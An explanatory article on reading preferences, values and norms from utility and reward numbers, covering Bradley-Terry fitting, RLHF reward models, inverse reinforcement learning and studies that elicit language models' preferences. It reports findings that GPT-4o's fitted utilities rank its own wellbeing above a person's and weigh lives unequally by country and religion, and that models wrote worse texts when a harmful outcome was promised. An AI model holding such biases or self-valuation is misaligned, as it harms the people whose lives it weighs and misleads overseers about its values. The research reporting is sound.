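# Reading preferences and norms from utility and reward numbers

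## What do the numbers in a utility or reward model stand for?

A utility function assigns a number to each option that an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour over time, assuming that the agent acts to make the total large. The agent may be a person, a committee, a firm or a computer program. Economists fit utility functions to the choices people make in experiments and markets. Chess organisations use a closely related method to rate players, and companies use reward numbers learned from human judgements to train language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text).

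In all these cases, someone turns a record of choices into a list of numbers. It is less obvious what we can conclude from those numbers. Suppose a fitted model gives blunt, honest answers a higher number than polite, evasive ones. The people who made the choices may like honesty more, they may think an answer has to be honest whether they like it or not, or they may have been following the instructions of whoever paid them to compare answers. Before trying to decide between these explanations, it helps to know what kind of number the model assigns.

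### Preferences, and when numbers can represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as subjective, because it always belongs to some agent, and comparative, because it ranks one thing against another. The ranking leaves open whether either thing is good. The notation $A \succeq B$ means that the agent ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$. If $A \succeq B$ holds but $B \succeq A$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.

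A utility function $u$ represents these preferences when $u(A) \geq u(B)$ holds exactly when $A \succeq B$ does. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare every pair of options, so that $A \succeq B$, $B \succeq A$, or both. They are transitive if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$ together imply $A \succeq C$. These conditions are sufficient because complete and transitive preferences put the options in tiers from worst to best, and numbering the tiers from the bottom gives a utility function. No utility function can represent a strict cycle, with $A$ above $B$, $B$ above $C$ and $C$ above $A$, because $u(A)$ would have to be greater than itself.

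Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone might have no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equal. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of the earlier trades, and a collector who saw the pattern might well stop.

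When there are infinitely many options, even complete and transitive preferences may not have a utility function. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* attributes to the economist Gerard Debreu, is a lexicographic preference between bundles of two goods. The agent takes whichever bundle has more of the first good and looks at the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. If the goods come in continuous amounts, no utility function represents this preference, because each amount of the first good would need its own separate stretch of the number line, and there are more amounts than separate stretches that fit on the line. Complete and transitive preferences do have a utility function if they are also continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the options never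 make the ranking jump.

How much we can learn about an agent's mind from these numbers depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. Preferences defined this way are automatically complete, since a person who has to pick will pick something, and a utility function is only a compact record of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A utility function is then a hypothesis about what lies behind the behaviour, and it can be wrong even when it fits every choice.

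### Order and distance

So far, the numbers represent only an order. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 1 and 0. Such a utility is called ordinal. We can tell which of two ordinal utilities is greater, but their averages are meaningless. For example, compare an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

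To learn whether the traveller finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, we need a different kind of question. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed asking about lotteries. We offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the two options seem equally good. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

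This is cardinal utility. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of differences are fixed, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Any two such functions for the same preferences satisfy $u' = a u + b$ with $a$ positive.

The method presupposes that people rate a gamble by its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

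$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, means that if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. The fourth, independence, means that if $B$ is at least as good as $A$, then a $p$ chance of $B$ with some $C$ otherwise is at least as good as a $p$ chance of $A$ with the same $C$ otherwise.

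Real people break the independence condition in a well-known way. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, a draw is made from a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain \$2,400 to a gamble with 33 tickets for \$2,500, 66 for \$2,400 and one for nothing. The same people prefer 33 tickets for \$2,500 to 34 tickets for \$2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would imply

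$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second implies the same line with the inequality reversed. So no assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices. One can call these people irrational or call the condition too strong, and decision theorists have done both. Either way, anyone who fits an expected-utility model to their choices will get numbers, and the numbers will misdescribe them.

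Even for an agent who meets every condition, the numbers do not measure pleasure, and they cannot be compared across people without further assumptions. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean something like pleasure and explained preferences by it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern start from the preferences and construct the utility to match. Two travellers may both rank Cardiff first and put Bangkok at 0.75, even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

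### Choices that vary

All of this assumes an agent who gives the same answer each time, which people and language models do not. A language model's answer can change with the order in which a question lists the options. Random utility models account for this inconsistency by adding noise. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) describes the general form, in which each option has a fixed utility, independent random noise is added to each utility at the moment of choice, and the agent picks the option with the higher total. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ then depends only on the difference between their utilities, and the distribution of the noise determines the formula.

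With one common choice of noise (the Gumbel distribution) the result is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the logistic function:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

Normally distributed noise gives a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Option $A$ has a mean utility $\mu(A)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(A)$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A) - \mu(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(A) + \sigma^2(B)}}\right),$$

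where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this version to the choices of language models, which they asked to pick between pairs of described situations, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They let each option have its own variance. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version for the same purpose, with every variance set to 1, so that the denominator is always $\sqrt{2}$.

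Here is what a gap between two utilities means under each formula.

| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstonian, variances of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 78% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 94% |
| 3.3 | 96% | 99% |

Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1.1 between two options' utilities means that the agent picks the higher one three times in four, and a gap of 2.2 means nine times in ten. Only the gap matters, so utilities of 1.1 and 0 predict the same choices as 51.1 and 50, or −3.9 and −5. A utility of 51.1 therefore means nothing without another utility to compare it with. To get a single set of numbers from a fit, Makur and Singh adopt the convention that the utilities sum to zero.

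Data can contradict the model. If people choose $A$ over $B$ 75% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 75% of the time, then under the model they must choose $A$ over $C$ 90% of the time, because the utility gaps add up. If the true figure is 60%, no set of utilities will reproduce all three percentages. Makur and Singh developed a statistical test for this kind of failure, which they say might be expected when preferences run in a circle or when choices depend on context, as when a football team does better at home. A fitting program will still return its best-fitting numbers in these cases, so the numbers alone are not evidence that a single scale exists.

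The gaps also differ from the distances that lotteries measure, because a Bradley-Terry gap reflects how reliably the agent picks the better outcome rather than how much risk the agent would bear to get it. A shopper who always takes the cheaper of two identical tins may save only a penny, but because the choice never varies, the best-fitting gap grows without limit. Makur and Singh exclude such cases by assuming that every probability stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Someone torn between two job offers may choose each nearly equally often, so the gap is small even though the choice matters enormously. Reading the gap as strength of feeling requires assuming that the noise is about the same size for every pair, and that people waver less as more is at stake.

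Even the ratios between utility gaps depend on the formula. To produce choice probabilities of 75% and 90%, the Thurstonian model with variances of 1 needs gaps of about 0.95 and 1.81, so the larger gap is about 1.9 times the smaller. Under Bradley-Terry, the larger gap is twice the smaller. This small discrepancy comes from the assumption about noise, not from a change in what the agent wants.

### Rewards for behaviour over time

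A utility function over holidays treats each choice as a single event. In much behaviour, though, one act changes what is possible next. Researchers describe such sequences with terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces these terms with the example of a thermostat. The state is the situation at a given moment, in this case the room's temperature. The action is what the agent does, which is to switch the heater on or off. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, such as "on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit, otherwise off". The reward function gives a number for each step, which here is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

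A good policy makes the discounted return large on average. The return adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, three comfortable steps are worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. If the room is too cold on the first step, the total falls to 1.71.

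A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The name comes from the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Whether this property holds depends on how we describe the state. For example, if a radiator stays hot for a while after the heater goes off, the description has to include the radiator's temperature as well as the room's, because a room at 69 degrees will warm up if the radiator is hot but not if it is cold.

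The return corresponds to the utility of the earlier sections, not the reward for any one step. A patient agent may accept several zero rewards in a row for a larger sum later, so a low reward for a step does not necessarily mean that the agent dislikes that step. Different reward functions can also lead to the same best policy.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

An engineer can write the reward function for a thermostat by hand. Nobody knows how to write one for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns the scores from human comparisons. In the standard recipe that Lambert sets out, a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called a labeller, marks the better one. The developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for each pair of request and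 answer. Training then adjusts this network to reduce $\log(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)})$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. This quantity is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice. It is 0.29 when the chosen answer scores 1.1 higher, 0.69 when the scores are level and 1.39 when the chosen answer scores 1.1 lower, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order affect its training most. The trained reward model replaces the hand-written reward function. It scores the language model's answers to further requests, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

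In the previous section's terms, the request is the state and the entire answer is one action. There is usually only one step and no discounting, so although the numbers are also called rewards, they are much closer to Bradley-Terry utilities than to the thermostat's rewards.

A reward model's scores also depend on which answers the labeller saw. The labeller preferred the chosen answer to one alternative, and both may have been wrong. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) deliberately use the name "reward model" rather than one that would suggest an accurate picture of human values, because it better fits the network's use as a training target. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model's scores with the trained language model's own preferences, which they measure separately, using the choices the language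 model makes.

### Preferences, values and norms

Preferences, values and norms are distinct. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. A value is a standard of what is good or important that an agent applies to many different choices, such as honesty or thrift. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that papers do not always separate the two senses.) A norm is a standard of what must, may or must not be done, which the members of a group expect one another to follow. A passenger on a crowded bus may prefer to sit, value kindness, and live where the norm is to give up a seat to anyone frail. An observer who sees the passenger stand up could explain it by kindness, the norm or a wish to stretch stiff legs.

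One number can stand for any of the three because comparison data record which option won but not why. A labeller may reject an answer because its tone grates, because it is misleading, or because the employer's instructions rule out that kind of medical advice. Each rejection enters the data as one chosen answer and one rejected answer, and each lowers the score of similar answers. Lambert and colleagues report that labellers generally get detailed guidance on which styles and values to put first, so the model learns partly from rules the labellers were given. The same problem arises outside machine learning. Lambert and colleagues cite behavioural economists who hold that what others call preferences may stand in for perceived norms, duties and legal constraints, and some doubt that preferences exist as things to measure.

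Some norms are also hard to represent with a score. "Never reveal a patient's records, whatever the benefit" gives confidentiality absolute priority, which is the lexicographic pattern described earlier. A large enough penalty for revealing records will produce the same choices over a short list of options, but a large enough benefit will always outweigh a finite penalty.

### From choices to numbers, and from numbers to people

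Anyone who uses such a model to describe people makes two inferences. The first is from choices to numbers, and it is harder than uniqueness theorems suggest. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that many utility functions describe the same choices, and that theorists usually respond by proving that only one function of a given form fits. They show that even then, utility functions that match larger and larger finite sets of choices can converge to a function other than the one that produced the data. Their proofs that recovery is possible rely on extra assumptions. For gambles over money, for instance, it is enough in many standard models to assume that people prefer a gamble that pays more in every circumstance. For two paragraphs of text, there is no similar agreement on what counts as an improvement.

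The second inference goes from the numbers to a claim about what people want or what they require of one another. More data of the same kind will not justify it. Lambert and colleagues connect this inference to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", and to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choosing something and judging it better. If labellers pick the shorter of two answers nine times in ten, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is 2.2, whether the labellers found the longer answer dull, thought it broke a rule, or wanted to finish the batch.

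## How are one agent's preferences recovered from its choices, and do the results predict what it does?

Under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models, an agent's utilities determine how often it picks one option over another. To recover its preferences, an observer finds the utilities that make its recorded choices most probable.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the usual procedure to GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI. To create the options, Autenrieth took 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching from a panel of experts and wrote three short scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one neutral and one that went against it. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1 to compare each pair ten times, five times in each order, because language models sometimes favour whichever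 option comes first. The share of the ten answers that went to a scenario estimates the probability that GPT-5.1 picks it over the other.

A list of 500 options makes 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection in which every option appeared equally often and fitted utilities to the answers. They then chose new pairs whose options had close fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Pairs with close utilities are worth asking about because their answers are hard to predict.

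Each candidate set of utilities assigns a probability to every recorded answer, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the set with the highest likelihood. Suppose that in 100 trials of each pair, an agent picks A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 88 times. Here is how four candidate sets compare under the Bradley-Terry model, with C fixed at 0 because the model depends only on differences between utilities.

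| Utilities of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | −207.9 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 62% | 62% | 73% | −165.1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | −153.3 |
| 3, 1.5, 0 | 82% | 82% | 95% | −162.1 |

Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three figures almost exactly. They make the record about 130,000 times as probable as utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 do, and about 6,600 times as probable as utilities of 3, 1.5 and 0 do.

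A fitting program does not try candidates at random. It follows the slope of the log-likelihood, which for each option $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j \big( w_{ij} - n_{ij}\, P(i \succ j) \big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$ in $n_{ij}$ trials. This is the number of wins the option had minus the number the model expects. A won 161 of its 200 trials. At utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 the model expects only 135 wins, so the program raises A. At 2, 1 and 0 it expects 161 and the program stops.

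Finally, researchers test the fitted utilities on pairs they held out of the fitting. They calculate the share of these pairs in which the agent usually picked the option with the higher utility.

Now suppose A beats C in only 60 trials, with the other two figures unchanged. The best-fitting utilities are about 0.93 for A, 0.46 for B and 0 for C. They predict 72 wins for A over C and 61 in each of the other two pairs, so every prediction is off by about 12 wins. If the model were true, chance would produce a misfit this bad less than once in ten thousand experiments, so no single scale accounts for these choices. The agent may be weighing price in one pair and location in another, but we can't tell the cause from these three figures.

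Two common checks, counting cycles and counting correctly predicted winners, would miss the problem. A still beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so there is no cycle, and the fitted utilities predict the winner of every pair correctly. Autenrieth reports both measures for GPT-5.1: 99.78% of sampled triples were transitive, and the fitted utilities agreed with the observed preference in 92.79% of comparisons. Both figures are far above chance, which is 75% for transitivity (two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles) and 50% for winners. They show that the model's answers follow a consistent order, but they are weaker evidence that the distances between its utilities mean anything.

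### Fitting a reward to sequences of actions

Pairwise fitting needs someone to pose the questions. Often an observer has only a record of behaviour, such as the streets a pedestrian takes to work. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such a record. In the maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the observer lists features that might matter, such as busy roads crossed or minutes spent walking uphill, and assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that each feature has a fixed weight and the weighted features add up. If $f(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along a path $\tau$ and $\theta$ the list of weights, the path's total reward is $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$, and the model gives it the probability

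$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}}.$$

With only two possible paths, this is the Bradley-Terry model with total reward as the utility. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the demonstrator (the agent being observed). The method is named for using the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the one that spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. The formula assumes that the result of each action is certain, so environments that involve chance need a modified version.

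The weights again come from maximum likelihood. The logarithm of $P(\tau)$ is $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ minus the logarithm of the sum, and differentiating that second term gives the model's own average feature totals. The slope is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \bar f_{\text{demonstrator}} - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau),$$

where $\bar f_{\text{demonstrator}}$ is the demonstrator's average and $\log L$ is the average log-likelihood per path. It has the same form as the slope for pairwise choices, with feature counts in place of wins.

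For example, a pedestrian might have three routes of equal length, which cross zero, one and two busy roads respectively. Over ten days she takes the first route seven times, the second twice and the third once, so she crosses an average of 0.4 busy roads a day. With a weight of 0, the model uses all three routes equally and averages one crossing a day. The slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the weight should fall. At a weight of about −1.06, the model also averages 0.4 crossings a day, and it predicts that she takes the three routes 68%, 24% and 8% of the time.

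A real street network has too many paths to list, so the program works backwards from the destination. It gives each junction $s$ a value

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + V(s')},$$

where $s'$ is the junction that street $a$ leads to and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking it. The probability of taking that street is then $e^{\,r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)}$. Following these probabilities forward from home gives the model's average feature counts without listing a single path. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show that transport economists use the same recursion in a route-choice model called recursive logit, which grew out of random utility models.

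Tran and colleagues warn that a model can match observed paths without recovering the preferences behind them. If the busy roads are also the noisy ones, the weight on crossings will include the pedestrian's dislike of noise, and the model will wrongly predict that a new footbridge changes her route. If roadworks closed a crossing and the observer did not know, the model will treat it as a crossing she chose not to use.

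### Separating preferences from mistakes

Both methods model a poor choice as random noise around the best one. But people and programs also make systematic mistakes, and a fit that doesn't account for them will treat them as preferences.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate a model's preferences together with the imperfections in its decision-making. In one of their games, a language model and a scripted partner each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. A model that contributes little may place little weight on the partner's earnings. It may also be considering only the current round, without accounting for the fact that a partner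 who copies its last move will contribute little in return.

Their utility function has weights for the agent's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between them and an environmental outcome. Five other parameters describe how the agent chooses: how closely its choices follow its utilities, how heavily it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. As before, if a candidate set of parameters gives probability 0.3 to the contribution the agent actually made, that decision multiplies the likelihood by 0.3. Abels and colleagues compute a probability distribution over all the parameters instead of a single best estimate, so when selfishness and short-sightedness explain a low contribution equally well, the result stays uncertain between them. The combined model predicted held-out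 choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning.

### Language models as the observed agent

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which isn't practical with a person. Mazeika and colleagues used this to test 23 models' preferences among 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

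Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. As models grew, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

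The result that drew the most attention concerned exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If two countries have the same $a$, then $N_X$ lives in one are worth as much as $N_Y$ in the other when $N_X / N_Y = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$. By this method, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imply that one life in Japan is worth about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. Its choices also rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Because the ratio grows exponentially with the gap $b_Y - b_X$, an error in the gap becomes a much larger error in the ratio. For example, doubling the gap from $a$ to $2a$ raises the ratio from 2.7 to 7.4.

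Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

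Something consistently biases GPT-4o's answers when it is forced to choose between countries. If its answers had been noise, or if it had been indifferent, averaging over both orders should have left no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an indifferent model tends to keep answering "A" (or, for some models, "B") whatever the order, and they found that treating such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit better. The bias disappears when the model may decline to choose, so it is disputed whether the bias counts as a value, and asking more questions with or without that option will not settle the dispute. One might say that it does not count, since the model takes the neutral answer whenever it can. Or one might say that training has taught GPT-4o to profess neutrality about human lives, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright.

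The two groups also report different but compatible findings about how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions in the middle of long programming logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer scale in opinion surveys, or asked for a number rather than words, and the models' answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries. A list that includes both kayaks and asteroids contains many easy comparisons, which keep the correlation high even if the close ones change. Mazeika and colleagues also kept the forced choice between two options in every variation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews research that also suggests that how consistent a model's values look depends strongly on how researchers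 elicit them.

### Utilities that change with the persona

A chatbot writes as a helpful assistant by default, but instructions can make it write as a villain or a contrarian. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful ones. They fitted separate utilities for each of seven personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant, so the assistant's ranking was almost useless for predicting the evil persona's, and slightly misleading. Fitted utilities therefore describe a model under particular instructions, or the default assistant if there is no persona prompt.

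The personas' preferences were encoded partly in the same way. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict the assistant's utilities. Its predictions on new tasks correlated with those utilities at about 0.87. Applied to activations from the evil persona, the same probe's predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.243. That is modest, but a probe that had learned only the assistant's ranking would have scored around −0.146. The probe also scored harmless responses above harmful ones for the assistant, and harmful ones above harmless ones for the evil persona. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text, did not show this reversal.

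They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma picked the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because it shows that something close to the fitted utility helps produce the choice. However, the experiment only covers choices between two options in a prompt.

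### Do the utilities work as incentives?

A person may well try harder for a prize that goes to a charity they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models behave this way. They first repeated the pairwise procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, with four sets of outcomes. Three were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth was political policies. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%. For any one religion, species or country, utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. So the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models.

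The country rankings also show that we can learn little about a model's reasons from its utilities. Every model's three highest-ranked outcomes involved saving 60 people in poorer countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh or the Democratic Republic of Congo. The models may favour some nationalities, or they may assume that sick people in these countries have less chance of treatment.

For the main test, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman ran each task twice, promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking in one run and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

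| What differed between the two prompts | Win rate of the first version | Model-and-task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | none expected |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The other rows rule out the simplest explanations. The appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. High-utility outcomes did no better than that ordinary prompt, so the models still had room to improve. The promised outcome did make some difference when it was harmful, because the models then wrote worse texts. Widening the gap between the two utilities did not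 increase the effect.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. That warning seems right, though their test measures only one link between preference and action. A good surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate equally carefully on all of them. Similarly, developers train language models to do every task well, so a model's preferences could affect what it chooses or recommends but not how hard it works. Earlier research by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman describe, is consistent with this. It found that preferences predicted which charities models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. Zhou and Ackerman also tested only seven models, leaving out the most capable ones available because of the cost.

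Abels and colleagues gave three language models 15 tasks from behavioural economics, such as dividing money with someone else or paying to retire carbon permits, and fitted utilities to the answers. The fitted utilities did not consistently predict how the models played three games in which self-interest, fairness and the environment pulled in different directions. Utilities fitted to play in one game, however, had some success predicting play in the others. The game fits included habits of planning and repetition as well as preferences, and one-off questions cannot reveal those habits.

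Fitted utilities predict more answers to the same kind of question well, and sometimes predict related choices. So far, they have predicted effort poorly and have been unreliable for behaviour that depends on what someone else will do.

### Testing answers that have no answer key

Economists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. In stated-preference economics, they estimate the value of goods such as cleaner rivers by asking people whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost, and they have no market price to check the answers against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose judging language models by the standards this field developed for its surveys.

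A survey has content validity if it asks the question it is meant to ask. For a language model, this includes whether the model is answering the question or recalling a published study. Construct validity requires that answers change as theory predicts, for instance by falling when the price rises, and that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. Criterion validity is how well answers match something closer to the truth, such as what people actually pay. Alexander and Kling add reliability (whether repeating the question gives the same answer), whether the setup rewards pleasing the questioner, and whether the respondent believes that the answer has consequences. GPT-4o's different answers on the two scales fail the requirement of construct validity, and the competition experiment tests criterion validity.

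Alexander and Kling tried the approach on a published survey about water quality in American river basins. They told each of six models that it was advising a household of four with a stated income, and asked it to vote yes or no on a policy that would cost between \$20 and \$3,000 a year for five years. The policies improved the local watershed, a watershed elsewhere, or a region about 25 times as large that contained the local one. To turn votes into values, they fitted

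$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta t)}},$$

where $t$ is the annual tax. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $\alpha - \beta t$ as the utility gap between the policy and no policy. The gap is zero at a tax of $\alpha / \beta$, which is the estimated willingness to pay. The table gives results for a household income of \$75,000 and a policy that would raise every area by one level on the survey's six-level scale of water quality.

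| Respondent | Do yes votes fall as the tax rises? | Value per year, local watershed | Value per year, whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No, it always voted yes on the two watersheds | No estimate | No estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | Barely, 87% yes at \$3,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mainly for the watershed elsewhere | No estimate | No estimate |
| GPT-4o | Mainly for the watershed elsewhere | \$3,156 | \$2,524 |
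| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes, 0% yes at \$3,000 | \$1,155 | \$1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes, 8% yes at \$3,000 | \$1,623 | \$2,066 |
| People in the original survey | Not part of this test | \$316 | \$300 |

The two newest models passed every test of theory that Alexander and Kling could score. Their valuations rose with income, were lower for a watershed that did not contain the home, and did not fall when the policy covered more land. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, however, gave the region a lower value than the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons, although for GPT-4o these reversals were within the margin of error. The survey respondents' averages dipped slightly in the same way, also within the margin of error. Alexander and Kling count it as an error when an adviser puts a lower price on a policy that offers everything another does and more, even though a person may care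 only about the nearest river.

Different measures agreed less well with each other. When Alexander and Kling asked Claude Haiku 4.5 directly for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers were between \$575 and \$1,650, yet it had voted yes at \$3,000 every time. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. Alexander and Kling also never swapped the order of "No" and "Yes" in the vote, so a habit of picking the second option might explain some of the flat results.

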